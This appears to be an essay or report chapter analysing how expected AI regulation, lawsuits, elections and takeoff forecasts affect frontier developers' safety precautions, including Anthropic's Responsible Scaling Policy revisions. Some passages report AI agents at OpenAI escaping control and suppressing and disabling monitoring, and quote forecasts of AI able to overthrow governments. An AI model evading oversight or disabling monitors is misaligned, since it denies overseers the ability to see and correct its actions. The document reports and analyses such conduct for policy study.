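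Attorney General Bonta used other laws instead. His office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, about four months after the attack, which is quick, but a judgment could still be years away. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

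The size of that threat depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents, the penalty for the two defendants would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misled customer as a separate violation, which would make the total far larger. The court orders could cost OpenAI more than either amount if they restricted how it tests new models.

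*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. If so, other developers have reason to expect similar suits, but they may also learn to disclose less. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents after publicly disclosing only 27, and the state's complaint relies on the larger number. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, so a developer might conclude that openness and secrecy are both risky.

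### Campaign spending as an alternative to compliance

A company can also spend money to change p. In the running example, a donation that cut p from 50% to 25% would reduce the expected sanction to $15 million. The developer's cheapest option before the donation was the $20 million precaution, so the donation is worth at most $5 million. If a law would cost the company $2 billion, for instance by delaying its best models, a $25 million donation would be worth making even if it lowered p by only two percentage points. Companies should therefore be more willing to fight expensive rules than cheap ones, and a company that lowers p also has less reason to take precautions.

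The largest political network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.)

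A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which is therefore paying to raise p.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Legislators could have learned that writing an AI law attracts expensive opposition, but also that the candidate who defeats its author will not necessarily oppose regulation.

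Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the election cycle. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) separately put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. That was enough to weaken the threat that candidates who opposed the industry would be badly outspent. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Employees can therefore put pressure on a company's leaders over political spending, as they can over poor safety practices.

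Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Donors who wanted to lower p seem to have got little for their money. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the results do not show that voters punished candidates for taking the group's money.

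### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. A month before the election, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

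The size of the victory was more surprising. While results were still coming in, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need only four Republicans. Hashim expected that in early 2027 Congress would pass a stronger law than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, one that would mandate testing, require government approval for the most powerful models and preempt less state law.

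That forecast also depends on the president. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Hashim's figures, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Suppose the election raised the chance that Congress passes a testing law from 20% to 70%, and there is a 40% chance that Trump then signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Then p rises from 8% to 28%, which is still too low to justify the precaution in the running example. Hashim thought the defeat made Trump more likely to sign, partly because AI companies would tone down their opposition.

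It is also unclear how much voters wanted AI regulation. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters were clearer about data centres, backing restrictions in all but one of the local and state ballot measures on them.

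Companies responded quickly to that message. Two days after the election, *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reported that the industry was offering money and concessions to make data centres more acceptable. This looks like an attempt to forestall regulation, but data centres need the consent of their neighbours, who can see them and vote on them, and the same companies may feel much less pressure to change how they test models.

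### Reasons to wait and reasons to prepare

A developer can learn from repeated reversals to wait, even if the probability of a law stays the same on average. Suppose that probability is 50%, and a precaution costs $20 million now or $60 million if the developer waits until a law passes in three years. Waiting has an expected cost of about $22.5 million in today's money, so the developer should act now.

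Now suppose an election a year away will push p to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability, and the precaution will cost $25 million right after the election. The developer can wait for the result, then buy the precaution if p rises and go without it if p falls. Waiting is the better choice, with an expected cost of about $13.6 million. The election gives the developer a reason to delay even though it hasn't made the law any less likely.

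Since 2024, AI developers have almost always had an American political or legal outcome to wait for, including a governor's decision, a Senate vote, a court ruling and two national elections. Dorsey's study of power stations suggests that firms in this position put off the investments that are hardest to reverse. If AI developers behave the same way, they would keep publishing policies, which are easy to change, and postpone more expensive precautions.

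The opposite view is that each failed attempt to ban state laws makes waiting riskier. The states have kept their power to regulate, and three passed frontier safety laws in the ten months after September 2025. A developer that took the SB 1047 veto as the end of state regulation would have been wrong within a year. With fifty legislatures, a bill also has many chances to pass, while opponents of regulation have to keep winning in Congress, in the courts or in every state.

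OpenAI seems to have adjusted to the continued failure of federal preemption. In August 2025 it argued against state rules that might drive start-ups out of California. A year later, as Kim reported, it supported what it called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt core safety standards first and these become the basis for a national law. A company that cannot stop state laws has reason to make them consistent, though the Hugging Face attack would also explain the change.

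Developers' safety practices provide less evidence than their political positions. Several companies published their first safety frameworks soon after the veto and the revocation, so they were not following each change in p closely. Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026, two months after Trump's order against state laws, but the timing does not prove a connection. After the midterms, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios on Anthropic and OpenAI asking for limits on AI development, and suggested they might want to block new competitors. Both companies had asked for regulation before the election, so its result cannot be the only reason.

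Outside audits offer a better comparison, because they are expensive and SB 1047 would have made them compulsory from 2026. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. But according to Mission Local, the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A statutory auditor might have had less freedom to accept those terms. Calvin argues that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. However, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

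Developers therefore have good reason to expect disclosure rules to last, because three states have adopted them and even the main federal proposal to displace those states' laws would have kept similar duties. They have had more reason to wait before preparing for compulsory testing or government approval, which legislators have repeatedly proposed and then dropped. If the new Congress seriously considers a law requiring either in 2027, developers' spending on testing before it passes would show whether they still expect the strictest provisions to be dropped.

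## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, when no American law required such a policy. Anthropic hoped that governments would later impose similar rules on every frontier developer. The company's later revisions to the policy, and the unusually open arguments about them, show how one developer responded when those rules were slow to arrive.

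### The 2023 design

In the policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights if the model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, by analogy with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3.

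In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

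The policy had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, because that would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

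### Regulation as part of the plan

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the policy to lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also expected rivals to adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. It thought the strictest safeguards would probably be ones that no company could implement alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

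Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic. He thought voluntary practices would be a "floor" for regulation if politicians came to care a lot about AI risk, and might be the best anyone could get if they did not.

Anthropic restrained itself partly to make laws more likely, which is nearly the opposite of forestalling them. The prospect of regulation still affects such a company, since a law would end its competitive disadvantage. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $300 million a year in business lost to less careful rivals. Adopting it now would cost $300 million if the developer expects a law to bind those rivals in one year, but $1.5 billion before discounting if it expects the law in five. Restraint therefore gets more expensive as regulation becomes less likely, even for a developer that never feared a penalty.

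Part of the plan worked. California, New York and the EU now expect large developers to have safety frameworks, but none requires them to pause or to adopt safeguards as demanding as those Anthropic had in mind for its most powerful models. Karnofsky found that policymakers care a great deal about feasibility, which makes it much easier to require what companies already do. Anthropic could show that writing a framework was feasible, but it never had occasion to show that pausing was.

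### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The clearest result came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The safeguards include programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. They also help protect the model weights from theft, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

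Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak on these topics. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the ASL-3 requirement. Many departments then had to cooperate to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure other companies hosting the models ran the classifiers too. A published goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get help from people with other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and thinks the focus on model weights may have taken effort away from more ordinary security work.

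When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, California had not yet passed SB 53, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were about three months away. The safeguards are therefore good evidence that a company can bind itself, but weaker evidence that it acted because it expected regulation.

Anthropic also made some small changes that relaxed its requirements. In 2024, it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, it revised the policy in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

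### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but promised less about future models.

| Issue | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two capability levels ahead | Set for one level ahead |
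| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the last of these thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

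Anthropic replaced the old promises with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risks, and explains why it is going ahead. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

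Williams and Freund point out that this reversed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

One of Anthropic's three stated reasons for the change was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that they were safe but did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Without clear evidence of danger, Anthropic could not make a strong case for other companies or governments to act.

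Another reason was what Anthropic called "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which the federal government put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Finally, Anthropic thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

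### Did poor prospects for regulation cause the change?

At least one Anthropic employee, Sam Bowman, put more weight on politics than Karnofsky does. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Bowman as saying that the company had misjudged the future policy environment and was working out which commitments would have the most effect in a less promising environment.

Karnofsky says the prospects for regulation did not prompt the rewrite, since they had been poor for some time. He mainly blames the policy's design. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, which could have obliged the company to pause for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Staff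 had worked hard towards ASL-3, which was difficult but achievable, but the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting that they did little to focus anyone's work.

The timing fits both explanations. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a few months after the SB 1047 veto and weeks after President Trump revoked the federal order on AI. But he had joined Anthropic full-time only that January, so he might have raised the design flaws then regardless of politics.

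Karnofsky's denial also covers only what triggered the rewrite and leaves open what Anthropic would have done if it had expected stronger rules. Some of the design flaws depend on that expectation. A promise to pause was such a burden because competitors would carry on, and Karnofsky allows that slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry did the same. If Anthropic had expected a law to hold everyone to the higher safeguards, it would have had much less reason to drop the promise. The tests would still have been ambiguous, and staff would still have felt pressure to interpret them favourably. Low expectations of regulation therefore probably explain part of the change, even if no particular political event triggered it.

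Version 3.0 gives some support to this view. Anthropic weakened its promises on pausing and on security against state attackers, neither of which any American legislature had required. It expanded disclosure, which SB 53 already required, and Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports broadly match the information that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice call for. Anthropic would make these changes if it were keeping only what the law will require of its competitors, but also if it had found disclosure more useful than rigid promises, which is Karnofsky's view.

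Nobody can measure the effect of expected regulation from this case alone, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if it had expected stricter laws. Anthropic is also unusual because it wanted regulation. It had made demanding promises partly in the hope that other developers would have to follow, so it had promises to withdraw when they did not. A developer that disliked regulation might never have made those promises, and its conduct might depend more on fear of a penalty. The case is better evidence of how expected regulation affects promises than of how it affects safeguards, since Anthropic lowered none of the protections it had in place.

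### The dispute over broken promises

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

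Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors did not hold back, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. Mowshowitz considers the earlier exception much narrower than the new policy. The exception applied when a competitor was first to reach a dangerous level of capability and Anthropic would add little to the risk, whereas under the new policy Anthropic may reach that level first.

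Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather the company be honest about that than make a promise it would not keep. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return. They add that Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone.

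The retreat could help or hinder legislation. Karnofsky thinks regulators might conclude that companies' statements about safety cannot be relied on, or that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation, and he considers both mostly true. Legislators also now have a prominent example of a company withdrawing a voluntary promise.

### Later versions and a voluntary delay

Anthropic has since made smaller revisions. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

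The new goals are not binding, but they seem to have motivated some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system met the goal.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. This was the kind of threshold that had worried Karnofsky. Anthropic based its judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done. Under the policy, it responds by keeping records of critical development work, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment.

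Karnofsky believed that a similar threshold under the old policy would have required either a pause or security that Anthropic could not realistically achieve in time. The comparison is imperfect because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do, and because Anthropic does not think its newest released model has met even the current threshold.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had nonetheless delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using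 it for research on making future models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

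The threat of regulation had grown by then because Democrats had won Congress four weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposed. Like Karnofsky in 2023, he wanted these practices to become a minimum standard, this time in a federal law that states could exceed.

But the election cannot be the only cause. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the recent acceleration of AI as his first concern. In October, Anthropic had scheduled a policy framework on the pace of development for January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

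A six-week delay is also much shorter than the several-year pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite a short-term cost.

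## When developers expect AI progress to outrun enforcement

A developer that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may doubt that a penalty due in 2030 will cost it anything. The expected-sanction formula has so far excluded this doubt because it sets the probability of sanction survival at 100%.

### Sanction survival in the formula

Suppose that each year brings a chance h that penalties become impossible to impose or stop mattering to the firm. The chance of getting through T years without this happening is (1 − h)^T, so the precaution pays if

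C < p × q × S × (1 − h)^T ÷ (1 + r)^T

In the running example, the precaution costs $20 million and the expected sanction, due in three years, is worth about $30 million today. If h is 10%, the sanction has about a 73% chance of surviving the three years, which reduces its expected value to about $22 million, and the precaution is still worth taking. If h is 30%, the chance falls to about 34% and the expected value to about $10 million, so the developer skips the precaution. The break-even value of h is about 13%.

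A higher h also shortens the delay that the threat can withstand.

| h | Expected sanction today, if due in three years | Longest delay at which the precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 million | 7.3 years |
| 10% | $22 million | 3.5 years |
| 20% | $15 million | 2.2 years |
| 30% | $10 million | 1.5 years |

In effect, h raises the discount rate. A developer with an h of 30% cares as little about a future fine as an ordinary company that could earn 57% a year on its money.

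Most people who expect a takeoff think the risk to enforcement varies from year to year. Someone who expects one to start in 2029 would consider a penalty due in 2028 almost certain to be enforced and one due in 2031 very doubtful. But for any single penalty, the developer only needs to estimate the chance that it can still be enforced on its due date. In the running example, the precaution is worth taking if the developer puts that chance above two-thirds.

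### How a sanction can fail

An AI catastrophe could destroy the courts, as in the objection to Tan's liability model, or the company itself. The company would gain nothing by escaping a fine this way, because it would lose everything else too. The $20 million it saved helps the company only if it spends the money before the catastrophe, for example on more computing power.

The company could also become so rich that the fine seems trivial. If its yearly revenue grew from $10 billion to $1 trillion, a $200 million fine would shrink from a week's revenue to less than two hours' worth. That might change how executives feel about the fine, but risk-neutral shareholders would still be $200 million poorer. They would care more about what the company could have earned in the meantime. If AI raised the return on investment above 26% a year, the precaution in the running example would not be worth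 its cost even if the penalty were certain to survive. The higher return belongs in r, and including it in h as well would count it twice.

Courts and regulators might keep operating but fall behind. The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua, and California took about four months to sue. A state can handle a few such cases a year. If AI agents caused hundreds, prosecutors could pursue only a handful, and most of the developers responsible would escape. But prosecutors can use AI too, and a model that reads a million log files overnight could make some investigations much faster.

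Finally, the evidence may be missing or out of date. By the time of a trial, the developer may have retired the model, and the engineers who tested it may have left. Some records may never exist. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI discovered that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

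SB 53 should produce more evidence, but slowly. According to National Law Review, the state has until January 1, 2027 to start publishing yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. The summaries will be anonymous, so victims will not be able to learn from them whom to sue. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma," in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A developer that expects governments to wait for good evidence has reason to expect a long enforcement lag.

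### How long enforcement takes

California can legislate quickly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to the governor's signature. The original bill did not include the transparency duties that now make up most of the law. Senator Scott Wiener added them on July 8, and his office announced them the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Developers therefore had only 83 days from when these duties first appeared to the governor's signature, and another 94 before they had to comply.

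Those dates make the process look faster than it was, because SB 53 replaced a bill that had failed. Tech Policy Press traces the process back to February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress then intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Counting from SB 1047, California took about 23 months to put a frontier safety law into effect, and the European Union took much longer.

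| Rule | Proposed | Became law | Duties begin | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | Possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems with sensitive uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 | Not before December 2027 |

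The European Commission's original proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so a long legislative process can also give a government time to catch up with the technology.

Penalties often take longer to impose than laws take to pass. The Midas Project's first complaint against OpenAI under SB 53 was ten months old in early December 2026. When the group made the complaint, Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the violation's severity and duration.

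Older cases against technology companies took widely varying amounts of time. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019, 16 months after confirming that it was investigating how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. Facebook was already under a 2012 privacy order, so the regulator had existing terms to enforce. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. The department won in August 2024, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit began. The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Google's shopping service in November 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in June 2017. Google's last appeal failed in September 2024.

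These are famous cases, and most lawsuits are simpler. Their lengths also understate the enforcement lag, because they leave out the time between the developer's decision and the investigation. Still, they suggest that the running example's three-year lag is not pessimistic. A developer with an h of 30% would take the precaution only if the penalty arrived within about 18 months. A case as fast as Facebook's could meet that limit if it began soon after the decision, but neither Google case would have come close.

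### What forecasters expect

Well-informed people disagree about when AI might transform the world, even within the same company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years.

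Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

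Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could make AI research much more productive without more computing power or new data, and whether each improvement would then speed up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of this. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would probably then accelerate greatly.

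If the risk is spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, Erdil's forecast implies a yearly risk of about 10%, and Kokotajlo's implies 28% or more. If that yearly risk also holds through the third year, and an intelligence explosion would cancel every penalty, a developer that agreed with Erdil would value the expected sanction in the running example at about $22 million and take the precaution. A developer that agreed with Kokotajlo would value the sanction at $11 million or less and skip the precaution.

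However, none of these forecasts is about penalties. Courts would still operate after minimal AGI, and might still operate even after an intelligence explosion. If Kokotajlo's chance is exactly 50% and only half of intelligence explosions would cancel penalties, the chance that a penalty survives three years rises to about 69%, and the precaution is just worth buying. A developer who dismisses the threat must therefore believe both that a takeoff is likely to come before the penalty and that the penalty probably would not survive it.

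Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to what a developer needs, because it concerns the power of governments. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a private capacity. His forecast is not an estimate of h either, because an AI that could overthrow a government might not do it. But at least one board member of a frontier developer considers it quite possible that the state could soon lose its power over AI.

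The length of the takeoff matters as well as its starting date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months. A takeoff of that length beginning when Wiener introduced SB 1047 would have ended before Newsom signed SB 53.

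In Gan's model, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about three more to cover the rest. The chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 75%, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over time) falls in those last three months. A penalty due after 15 months would therefore have about a 71% chance of coming before any catastrophe, compared with 25% for one due after 18 months.

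If the developer in the running example decides on the first day of this takeoff, an expected sanction due after 15 months is worth about $25 million, but one due after 18 months is worth only about $9 million. A single adjournment could therefore determine whether the threat is strong enough to justify the precaution. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also considers a 25% chance of catastrophe. At 25%, even a sanction due after 18 months would be worth about $26 million, which is enough to justify the precaution.

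Regulation could also change how long the takeoff lasts. In Gan's model, a common rule on how much computing power developers may use for capability research lengthens it from 18 months to 69, so a penalty that took three years would arrive about halfway through. Developers who expect such a rule to hold have more reason to take other penalties seriously. If they expect no enforcement, they race, and the takeoff may be over before most penalties can arrive. As with the reforms Rodrik studied, either expectation can help bring about the outcome developers expect.

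### The last-period problem

Managers of failing companies face a similar situation. In *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets*, Arlen and Carney (1992) asked why managers lie to investors when the truth usually comes out and the penalties can be severe. They argued that much of this fraud happens when managers fear that they are in their last period of employment. Managers who admit that the company is failing will probably lose their jobs, while hiding it might give them enough time to rescue the company. A fine that the company pays two years later hardly affects this choice, because without a rescue the managers will be gone by then.

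Game theorists have found the same problem in repeated games. If two players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because cheating can't be punished afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the players do not know when the game will end, they can keep cooperating as long as another round is likely enough.

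The parallel with AI is close in one respect, since the decision-makers in both cases expect an end to come before the punishment. Increasing the punishment therefore does little to deter them. If a developer is certain that the courts will be powerless by 2030, no fine due in 2031 will deter it, however large.

The differences matter more for what governments can do. In a manager's last period, the company may collapse, but the courts still work and can fine or imprison the manager. Arlen and Carney therefore favoured holding the responsible individuals liable instead of the company. Individual liability would not help if the courts had stopped working, because an executive who expects a takeoff to put the company beyond the courts' reach would expect the same for its executives. It would help if the executive only expected to have left the company by then.

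A failing company also has little left to lose, while a frontier developer may be growing quickly and have valuable assets at stake. The failing company's managers can usually tell from its accounts that it will soon fail, but a developer has only a forecast, which its own staff may dispute.

Shareholders can have a last period too, if they sell before a penalty arrives. Spindler (2011) showed that some level of company liability can deter fraud perfectly, even when shareholders would gain from the fraud, as long as they do not all sell while the false information inflates the price. The same reasoning should apply to a developer that secretly skips safety tests. Buyers cannot discount its shares for a penalty they do not know about, so shareholders who plan to sell within a year have little reason to object. Those who plan to hold for ten years have more reason to object, unless they expect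 AI to make the penalty irrelevant.

### Why a distant penalty may still count

Leaders of AI companies have reason to be cautious about their own forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were the most likely to underestimate AI. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

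If the same pattern held over longer periods, a takeoff that a chief executive expected in two years could take up to six, and a penalty due in three years might well come first. But Todd's results also give little reason to expect developers to be completely wrong, since the leaders were closer to the truth than most of their critics.

A company that plans for an AI takeoff usually plans to survive it. Investors in a developer are paying for profits that may come in the 2030s, and they can collect those profits only if a legal system still protects property. That same system could also enforce a fine. A company can reasonably expect to keep its profits and avoid penalties only if it would be both rich and beyond the government's control. That is conceivable for a developer that expects a decisive advantage, but an ordinary takeoff does not guarantee it.

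Many people who influence a developer's conduct also have shorter time horizons than its chief executive. An insurer that sells a one-year policy cares about claims that year, and if it charges more because the developer has no outside testers, the developer pays the higher premium almost immediately. A compliance manager may worry about losing their job over a lawsuit in 2028 even if they have no view on an intelligence explosion. How much their concerns matter depends on who makes the decision. A compliance manager can probably insist on proper incident reports but not on a three-month delay to the company's most important model.

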